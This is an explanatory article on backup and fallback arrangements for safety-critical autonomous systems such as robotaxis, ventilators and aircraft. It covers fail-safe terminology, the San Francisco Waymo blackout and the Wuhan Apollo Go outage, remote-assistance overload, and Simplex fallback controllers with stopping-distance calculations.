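# Backup arrangements for safety-critical autonomous systems that are shut down, and why they are left out to save money

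## What must still work after an autonomous system stops?

Backup arrangements for safety-critical autonomous systems are the equipment, people and written procedures that protect life and health after such a system stops. An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step, and it is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill. Examples include driverless taxis, ventilators that adjust themselves to a patient, controllers that dose disinfectant into drinking water, and software that balances an electricity grid. A system can stop because of a fault or an attack, and sometimes the operating company (any organisation that runs such a system, including a hospital or water utility) switches it off on purpose. A backup costs money every year but may go unused in most years, so companies often do without one.

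A worker can easily make a welding robot in a car factory safe by pressing the emergency stop. The arm halts, and the factory loses some production. Switching off a ventilator that delivers the wrong pressure removes that danger, but the patient may be unable to breathe without it. An aircraft in flight must still be flown until it lands. On an electricity grid, generation has to match consumption from second to second, whether or not the controlling software is running.

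Shutting down a safety-critical autonomous system removes both the hazard it poses and the service it provides. Whether people are safer afterwards depends on what replaces that service and how quickly. For example, a faulty ventilator that still delivers some air may be better than no ventilator for the two minutes it takes a nurse to fetch another.

Some machines need working equipment after they stop, even though nobody depends on their output. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, whose magnets store roughly ten gigajoules of energy. Cutting the power leaves that energy in the magnets, so protection systems have to detect the failure and release the energy in a controlled way. Sakharov argues that the path between two states must be safe, as well as the states themselves. The same holds for a car that has to cross two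 lanes of traffic to reach the shoulder.

### The basic terms

Engineers call a design fail-safe when a failure leads to a state that endangers nobody, usually a stop. Railway signalling is the classic example. Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* describes a circuit in which a current runs from one rail to the other through a relay, and a train on that section makes the current bypass the relay. The signalling system treats a relay without current as a train on the line. A broken wire also cuts off the current, so a failed circuit normally makes other trains wait as if a train were present, which delays passengers but keeps the trains apart. Drivers also know not to pass a signal that has gone dark in a power cut, according to Network Rail's *Signals and points failure*.

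A fail-operationalSystem keeps performing its function after a failure. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that loses one sensor and continues on the others. For such systems, availability, the share of time in which the system can do its job, affects safety as well as revenue. A system can also continue in degraded mode, with less speed, less capacity or a smaller range of tasks, as many car engines do in "limp home" mode.

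The fallback is whatever takes over the function when the autonomous system stops. It can be another controller, a person or a simpler procedure, such as a nurse squeezing a hand-operated bag in place of a ventilator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a narrower term, "fallback mode", for medical devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment themselves. The FDA's *Draft Guidance* lists ventilators, infusion pumps and dialysis equipment as possible examples. Fallback mode is the state a device enters when it stops because it has detected a fault, according to the FDA definition reproduced by the consultancy RegDesk. This definition excludes devices that stop without detecting a fault and devices whose supplier has ended the service they depend on.

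Redundancy means having more equipment, software or staff than normal operation needs, such as a second steering motor. A backup is independent if the event that stops the main system does not also stop the backup. Two pumps on one power cable are redundant but not independent, because a cut cable stops both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that definitions of several of these terms in writing on automated driving overlapped and partly contradicted one another, and proposed a test. For a given combination of faults, f, the operability o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides it, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. A value of −1 means the system is fail-unsafe for f, and 0 means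 it is fail-safe. If the value is 1, the system is fail-operational when its available performance is at least the nominal performance expected of a fault-free system, and fail-degraded when it is lower. Many engineers use "fail-operational" less strictly, and include systems that keep only a minimal level of service.

If a patient cannot breathe alone, a stopped ventilator does not score 0 on the test, because stopping it is safe only if something outside the machine supplies the air.

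Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car that steers electronically with two motors, A and B. Motor A fails and exerts no torque. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can't supply even that much, the steering is fail-unsafe. Motor A fails in the same way in all three cases, so a manufacturer's statement that a component is fail-safe is of little use without information about the rest of the system.

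The label also covers only the faults that somebody considered. Stolte and colleagues point out that a single unforeseen combination of faults can invalidate it for the whole system. In September 2008, an electrical fault at CERN released several tonnes of helium into the accelerator tunnel. Sakharov reports that the flow was substantially larger than in the worst incident that an earlier risk analysis had treated as credible.

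### Why a minimal risk condition may not be a safe state

When an automated road vehicle cannot continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state such as being parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre that gets it there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk.

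A stop carries "minimal" risk if the vehicle has no less risky option at that moment. It is "safe" only if the remaining risk is within a limit that society or a regulator accepts, and the least risky option can still exceed that limit. For example, a car that loses its steering in the middle lane of a motorway may have no better option than to brake where it is, which leaves it stationary in fast traffic.

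Official texts do not consistently distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined the minimal risk condition as a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but its definition of the minimal risk manoeuvre equated that state with "a safe condition". Among technical standards, Stolte and colleagues found one draft that treated the minimal risk condition as the safe state and a technical report that separated the two. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Papers from the drafting use the term "mitigated" risk condition, a weaker term than "minimal". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposed guidance text that listed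 stopping in lane as a possible end state, along with stopping on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examine in detail what to do with a vehicle that has stopped in a bad place. They consider a private car with remote assistance, meaning that an operator at a distance helps when the car is stuck. The operator can leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic, or have it limp to a better place. Moving it is also risky. The connection may drop halfway, the damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers already steering around it may be confused when it moves. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the operator may face two unacceptable options. As a remedy, they suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself on a road where an emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle that road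 when nothing is wrong.

This is a demanding rule, and it could close many roads to automated cars. The case for it depends partly on how often bad stops occur, which Kröger and Brettin did not measure. Their risk levels are illustrative, and their scenarios came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They accept that a stop on an urban street is generally less dangerous than one on a motorway, because the difference in speed is smaller. Earlier work they cite would judge a stopping position by combining how often vehicles stop, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. On that view, a company can tolerate a poor stopping place if stops are rare and a recovery crew arrives within minutes. The safety case then depends partly on the crew, so cutting the crew to save money changes the risk of every stop.

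Sometimes no proper stop is available. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection degrades inside the site, the operator loses control, and the car's software is outside the conditions it was designed for. Neither can carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre. The car could brake hard in a straight line as a last resort, but several of the same researchers judged this unsafe, under their assumptions, in an earlier simulation of an urban road with another vehicle following. The 2026 paper proposes that a car should operate, with or without remote help, only where it can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition.

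The definitions also miss harm that happens without a collision, because they refer to the risk of a crash. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) documents cases in which stopped driverless taxis blocked ambulances. Such a delay can harm the patient.

### How a system is lost, and how much warning there is

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, from power failure and flash ice to a lost radio link and a cyberattack. All of them arise on or around the trip. For autonomous systems in general, the list also has to include decisions that people take in offices:

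- A fault in hardware or software often comes without notice, although self-monitoring can reveal wear, or the loss of a spare component, before the function fails.
- A lost connection is sudden when a network fails. Dead spots stay where they are, so an operating company can map them.
- An overload, in which demand exceeds what the system or its support staff can handle, usually builds up over minutes or hours. It gives warning to a company that watches the queue.
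- An attack gives little or none. The attacker chooses the moment and may disable the backup first.
- A supplier's withdrawal, such as the end of a contract or a discontinued online service, normally comes with weeks or months of notice. A bankruptcy or a blocked account may come overnight.
- A deliberate shutdown is a stop that the operating company, a supplier or an authority orders. The company can pick a quiet hour for its own shutdown, unless it has just discovered a danger that cannot wait or a regulator demands an immediate stop.

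A warning is useful only if the company or machine receiving it has prepared to act on it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of method in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. Reactive methods respond once the system has detected a problem, while proactive ones keep several fallback options available while the outcome is still uncertain. In the research they survey, designers mostly use reactive methods for internal faults. This suits sudden faults, but when a weakening signal or a supplier's letter gives advance warning, it wastes the time available to prepare.

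### Three questions that decide what backup is needed

The fallback must be working before the stop begins to cause harm. If a system gives warning a time w before it stops, and harm begins a time h after it stops, the fallback has to be working within w + h of the warning. If there is no warning and harm begins within a few seconds, only equipment that is already running can meet this deadline. When harm takes several hours to begin, a technician on call may be enough.

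A fallback needs to last until the autonomous system is restored or replaced. One that works for ten minutes may fail on the second day, when batteries are flat and staff are exhausted. The length of the outage depends partly on its cause, because swapping a broken unit takes far less time than replacing a supplier.

What must still work depends on how many people are exposed and how well they can protect themselves. A passenger can often leave a stopped car, but a sedated patient can do nothing. The number of people affected at once also determines how much redundancy is enough. One spare ventilator covers a ward against a single fault, but not against a software error in every machine.

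The entries below are rough estimates, which shift with the patient, the road and the size of the water tank.

| System | How soon harm begins | How long the gap may last | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Within minutes, if the patient cannot breathe alone | Minutes with a spare at hand; days if a hospital loses many machines | The patient, who usually cannot act |
| Driverless taxi | Within seconds in a fast lane; perhaps never in a parking bay | Minutes to hours, until staff restart or remove it | Passengers, other road users, people waiting for an ambulance |
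| Water-dosing controller | Often hours, while stored treated water lasts; sooner if a pump keeps overdosing | Hours to days, with staff dosing by hand meanwhile | Everyone on the supply, mostly unaware |
| Hospital alarm system | When a monitored patient next deteriorates, then within minutes | Hours to days | All monitored patients on the affected wards |

The water controller has no safe state that engineers can leave it in, even though a shutdown takes a long time to cause harm. If the dosing pump stops with the controller, untreated water eventually reaches the taps. If the pump keeps running at its last setting, the dose may be wrong as soon as the flow changes. Stored water gives someone time to take over, but only if someone notices that the controller has stopped.

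When the alarm system is down, the timing of any harm depends on chance. Suppose a ward has 30 monitored patients, and each has on average one emergency per 100 days that only the alarm would reveal in time. The ward can then expect 0.3 such emergencies a day, or about 0.01 in a one-hour outage and 0.9 in a three-day outage. The one-hour outage will most likely pass without any. A hospital that has had several short outages without harm has therefore learned very little about how it would manage a long one. For a long outage, it would need extra staff at the bedside and a downtime procedure, which is a written method for working without the computer system.

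## What happened when whole fleets of driverless taxis stopped?

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a routine that worked in small power cuts. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Under the same routine, Waymo's cars stood still at junctions, and some blocked trams, buses, fire engines and an ambulance. The cars could still drive, but many were waiting for a person to respond to them. Three months later, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan in one evening after a fault in the operating company's own system. The company has not explained the fault.

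### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to remote assistance and waits until someone confirms that it can cross. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote worker gives advice but does not take over the driving. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's blog post about the blackout, says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

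Waymo (2026) gave the order of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services in the state. The company detected some traffic signals without power from noon. The electricity utility, PG&E, said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, Smart Cities Dive reported. For the first few hours, Waymo's cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, the company began calling some cars back to their depots because its own buildings had also lost power.

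Around 5 pm, the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. Remote staff took longer to answer, and some of the waiting cars stayed where they were, which added to the congestion. Around 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or bring them in. The service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

Waymo therefore had about five hours between the first dark signals and the overload, and it let almost another hour pass before suspending the service. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that it delayed because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and because it wanted passengers already on board to reach their destinations. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an operational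 management failure. That seems right, since the cars were doing what their designers intended, and the people in charge could have taken most of them off the road by mid-afternoon.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) found that complaints peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark junctions, so the withdrawal probably added work for remote staff who were already behind.

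### How many cars stopped, and what they blocked

In January 2026 Waymo refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo published the numbers three weeks later. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both mistakenly refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, when the figure is the number of stops. According to Waymo, 829 cars drove in the blacked-out area at some time between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops in total, or nearly two per car.

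The commission counts a stop when a car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that each case must be reviewed to tell whether the car needed help, and its total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. But the total doesn't show how long each stop lasted, so a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. KQED reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks, and SFCTA reports at least 63 in all. The figures may differ because the sources counted differently the two cars that Waymo says police or firefighters moved. But city records contain at least four cases in which emergency crews moved a car.

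For the same Saturday, SFMTA counted 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars, against six on the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 involved a Waymo car blocking a bus or tram, and one of those vehicles lost 41 minutes. The fire department's records contain three further cases:

- At 2:20 pm the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for the units behind them.
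- At 5:14 pm a dispatcher sent out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff phoned Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the city did not report what happened to the patient.
- Shortly after 5:30 pm a car blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire in Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who was on hold with Waymo at 5:45 was still on hold at 5:53.

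The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the backlog began, so the overload does not explain every obstruction.

Waymo runs a telephone hotline for police, fire and ambulance crews who need a car moved. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, there were about 40% more calls to the city's emergency number than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets.

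The hotline should have been the fallback when remote assistance could not move a car, but the blackout overwhelmed both at once. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to step in that time too.

### Why remote assistance overloads so suddenly

The number of remote staff busy at any moment is the number of cars, times the requests each car sends per hour, times the seconds each request takes, divided by the 3,600 seconds in an hour. A hypothetical company has 800 cars. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, and a worker needs 30 seconds to answer it. Those requests add up to 24,000 seconds of work an hour and keep about 7 people busy. With 20 people on duty, the company would seem to have plenty of spare staff.

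In a blackout, each car keeps reaching junctions where the traffic lights are out. Suppose it now sends six requests for help an hour, and each takes 60 seconds to answer because the junction is crowded and hard to judge. The work rises twelvefold, to 288,000 seconds an hour, and the company needs 80 people. Its 20 people can answer only 1,200 of the 4,800 requests that come in each hour, so the backlog at first grows by 3,600 an hour.

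The backlog's growth soon slows, because waiting cars send no new requests. It levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. At six requests an hour each, that is 200 moving cars, with the other 600 stopped in the street. Each stopped car then waits about half an hour for an answer, drives for ten minutes and stops again. Ten minutes after the overload starts, nearly half the fleet is already standing still.

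Hiring 60 more people for a rare evening is the expensive remedy. The same 20 people could keep up if the company parked 600 of the cars early, or changed the software so that each car sent one and a half requests an hour instead of six. The company would lose some fares by parking cars early, and the software change might reduce safety because people would check fewer crossings.

Waymo has not published how often its cars send requests, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers. KQED reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. Tandon and colleagues describe the 70 as the team available at any time. If 70 is instead the whole staff across all shifts, far fewer people were at work that evening.

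### What Waymo changed

The company says in its defence that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that a spike in requests caused the delays. Both claims can be true. The crossings show that the cars could handle a dark junction, but the total presumably includes any car that crossed only after waiting twenty minutes.

Waymo said in its filing that it had already made two changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests they send. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that managers can act sooner. In the example, the first change lowers the requests per car and the second leaves more time to park the fleet. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that at the hearing the company also promised emergency services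 a line that stays open during large events.

Waymo's representatives did not give the hearing a number for the extra staff. They also would not commit to feeding the fire and emergency departments' "avoid the area" notices directly into the cars' software, as the departments had requested. Doing so would make crews who need a clear road less dependent on someone at Waymo answering the phone.

### The Wuhan failure of 31 March 2026

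Wuhan is one of the main cities for Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. From 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, people phoned the Wuhan police about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

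Some cars stopped on elevated ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Lu Guanggu, a passenger in one of them, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the doors would open but the traffic seemed too dangerous to get out. Lu phoned customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency call system responded, and the 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

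Other passengers had mixed results with the emergency button. One pressed it several times, but the system hung up each time. That passenger then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, who read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. After waiting ten, the passenger used the button, got through within seconds, and walked away from the car.

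Very little is known for certain about the cause. The police announced a preliminary finding of "system failure", which could describe almost any cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Lu's account fits this view, since the car could still drive once a person or system instructed it to. A July commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), presents the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a built-in rule to stop on the spot, but names no source. The failed help calls do not settle the question, because an overloaded call centre could have caused them as easily as a broken network.

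Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired. Other companies therefore cannot check their own fleets for the same weakness.

If Zhu is right, the cars may have done what their designers intended. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses its connection on a quiet street, but it blocks a city's main roads when 100 cars that depend on one central system all do it. Zhu argued that the cars should at least have pulled over to the roadside first, which would require enough working equipment on board to find a place without help.

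Collisions almost certainly happened, but their number is unknown. Police reported that nobody was hurt. Wang mentions videos of cars that other drivers had hit from behind, and The Next Web (2026) describes a clip that appears to show a crash on a highway. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) shows a damaged SUV whose driver came upon an Apollo Go car that had suddenly stopped. It reports that the authorities held both sides liable, which would mean they saw the stopped car as part of the cause.

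Waymo resumed carrying passengers within a day of its blackout. Baidu stopped taking bookings anywhere in Wuhan on 1 April, and China's regulators paused new licences nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Passengers could order cars in a few outlying districts from August. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that in late November local officials described road tests in one district as preparation for a phased return of commercial service.

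### Strandings since then

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. They got stuck without any equipment having to fail first. Some idled until their batteries were flat and had to be towed. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that the cars blocked traffic for hours. At least one caught fire after driving over a firework, but nobody was injured, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). A car waiting in traffic is safe only while it has power to move again. Once its battery is flat, remote advice can't move it, and the company has to get a tow truck through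 the same traffic.

Heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars caused traffic jams. That was still far fewer than in December. The two events differ too much for a fair comparison, but acting on the forecast probably helped, because cars in a depot cannot block a road.

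Waymo had expanded to 15 American cities by August 2026, and its cars kept running into situations that the company had no planned response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A larger fleet also sends more requests for help when something goes wrong everywhere at once.

### Why nobody can say how often this happens

The June 2026 review by Tandon and colleagues compiles 11 entries from news reports, hearings and official filings, and sorts them by whether the weakness lay in perceiving the scene, planning a response or controlling the vehicle. One entry describes an earlier, smaller incident like the one in Wuhan. In 2023, about ten driverless taxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In Austin, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as intended, but partly blocked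 traffic, including on a ramp. The review covers more than its title suggests, including a delivery robot that held up a fire engine and a car that drove away from police officers.

The review identifies several ways stopping can cause harm, but it cannot show how often they occur. Tandon and colleagues call their cases a small sample and note that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently and to separate systems. Calculating a rate would require the total number of stops and the distance driven. A useful rate would also have to account for how long each stop lasted and what it blocked.

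The San Francisco figures suggest how much public reports miss. On the day of the blackout, the city received 42 reports, while Waymo recorded 1,593 stops, or about 38 for each report. Many of those stops were probably short and harmless, but the 42 reports are also incomplete, since transit controllers described more incidents verbally than anyone wrote down. Waymo sends stoppage data to the state commission every quarter but claims confidentiality for it, so the commission could calculate a stoppage rate, but the city, which needs clear roads for its ambulances, could not.

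### Do the cars still make people safer?

Defenders of the cars reply that a stationary vehicle rarely hits anyone, and that human drivers do far more damage. At the March hearing, Waymo's Michael Magee said its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. In November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026).

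These are the companies' own figures, and outside data do not easily confirm them. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a tally of Waymo's filings in California, gives 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than in the quarter before. It has no comparable figure for human drivers and does not separate scratches from serious crashes. Cars with a good average record can also be a serious danger in one kind of place. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways after cars had driven into work zones, which the state called "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Popa reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

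Still, San Francisco is probably safer with Waymo's cars than without them, on this evidence. If the 88% figure is accurate, the cars had 12 serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have caused. Delays and blocked roads would have to do as much harm as the 88 avoided crashes to cancel that benefit, and no source records any injuries from the December blackout.

Waymo's reduction in crashes comes from millions of ordinary trips. The company would keep that reduction if its cars pulled over to the kerb or returned to their depots early in a blackout, so it does not justify the way they stopped. The choice in December was between different ways of handling junctions where the traffic lights had lost power, and Waymo has since chosen one with fewer checks.

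Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the checks were preventing crashes. The company reported no incidents in 7,000 crossings, but by a standard rule of thumb in statistics, the true rate could still be about one in 2,300. That would be far too high for junctions that cars cross thousands of times in an evening. Remote staff had also confirmed some of those crossings, so the record does not show how safe the cars are without remote confirmation.

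Crash averages also leave out a major earthquake, the emergency that worries San Francisco most. The city's planners expect another one, with fires from broken gas pipes and damage to roads that people need for evacuation. SFMTA argues that the risk grows with fleet size, and that preparing for an earthquake matters more than working out exactly what the cars did in December. An earthquake could cut power, mobile service and road access within a minute, so a company would not have several hours to recall its cars.

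## How does a fallback controller take over in time?

If a driverless car's main computer fails at motorway speed, equipment on board has to start bringing the car to a stop within a fraction of a second, which is too soon for a remote worker to respond. Engineers usually use four parts to do this. The main controller is complex and runs the machine in normal operation. A much simpler fallback controller does one thing reliably, such as bringing the car to a halt. A monitor watches for signs that the main controller is failing or steering the machine into danger, and when it detects them, a switch gives control to the fallback.

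### Guarding a complex controller with a simple one

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It lets them use software they cannot prove safe. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper that the computer scientist Lui Sha co-wrote.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slow program always sorts correctly, but they cannot prove this for the fast one. They run the fast program first, let it rearrange the items but not alter them, and check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

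A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's monitor therefore accepts a command only if the simple controller could still keep the machine stable afterwards. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Sophisticated software written for the 777 normally flies the aircraft, while a secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

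The fallback controller can do less than the main one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to controllers that learn from data, requires only that the fallback can maintain or restore safety. A car's fallback controller therefore needs no route planning, and engineers can verify it far more thoroughly. Some designs don't require proof in advance that the fallback is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 fighter aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

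The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce run-time assurance, the wider family of methods that includes Simplex.

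ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) makes the pattern an industry standard. It gives manufacturers a possible route to approval for functions they cannot certify in the usual way, such as an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. It also saves them money, because later updates to the main controller need less recertification.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, describe two demanding rules. First, the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the safety level required of the whole function, even though the main controller does not. Second, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition in which the main controller may operate. If either is missing for some condition, the manufacturer must develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

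### The last moment at which braking still works

A fallback controller has to take over while the machine is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the controller can keep meeting every safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes recoverable states from admissible ones, which meet every limit now. A monitor that waits for a limit to be broken is useless. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but which no controller can save.

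For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary is its stopping distance. At speed v and constant deceleration a, the car needs v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres to stop. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and braking at 3 m/s², about a third of what good tyres can manage on a dry road, needs 8.3 seconds and 104 metres.

That calculation assumes the brakes come on at once, but a handover has four steps:

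1. Detect: the monitor registers that the main controller's commands have stopped arriving, or that they would lead to an unrecoverable state.
2. Decide: the monitor rules out a brief glitch and selects a response that the remaining equipment can carry out.
3. Switch: the brakes and steering stop accepting commands from the main controller and accept them from the fallback.
4. Stabilise: the fallback controller slows the car, keeps it on its path and holds it still once it has stopped.

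If the first three steps take half a second, the car travels another 12.5 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs about 117 metres to stop. In general, with a delay of t seconds, the distance to the obstacle must be at least vt + v²/(2a).

Even this is too optimistic if the main controller fails by accelerating. If it speeds the car up at 2 m/s² during the half second, the car reaches 26 metres per second and needs about 125 metres in total. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst the main controller can do before the fallback takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common way to do this, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the machine's state can change in one time step.

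The fallback may also have to give control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay with the fallback until a set condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return to the main controller as soon as the machine is safe again. An unlatched system suits a brief intervention, but near the safety boundary it can switch repeatedly between controllers. If the main computer has failed, a latched system is the obvious choice.

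### What has to keep working during the stop

For the nine seconds or so between the failure and the standstill, several things need power and data:

- the fallback computer and the monitor
- the brakes, and at least enough steering to hold the lane
- the sensors that the fallback controller uses
- the data links between these parts
- the brake lights and hazard lights, which have to stay on after the car has stopped

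The sensors can be very simple. Zheng and colleagues describe a tested design, "Blind Safe Stop", for a car that has lost all external positioning. The design uses only wheel speed and the angle of the steering gear. The car can follow its intended path for a few seconds, but it cannot detect obstacles in its way.

Pulling onto the shoulder requires much more, because the car has to locate the shoulder, check that it is free, and use side- and rear-facing sensors to find a gap in traffic. If the car shifts sideways at one metre per second, crossing a 3.5-metre lane takes 3.5 seconds. Holding its speed while crossing and then braking to a stop takes 11.8 seconds and about 192 metres in total, before any delay in the handover. Each further lane adds 3.5 seconds and almost 90 metres.

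### The fail-safe condition in mathematical form

In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues define what a fail-safe response has to achieve. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is:

Π(σ) = { π : for some finite K, xₖ ∈ S(σ) for 0 ≤ k ≤ K, and xₖ ∈ M(σ) for all k ≥ K }

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ (sigma) is the mode, which records what has gone wrong, such as a dead camera or a failed brake circuit.
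- k counts time steps, starting from 0 when the fallback takes over.
- xₖ is the state of the car at step k, including its position, speed and heading.
- π (pi) is a policy, a rule that turns the available information into steering and braking commands.
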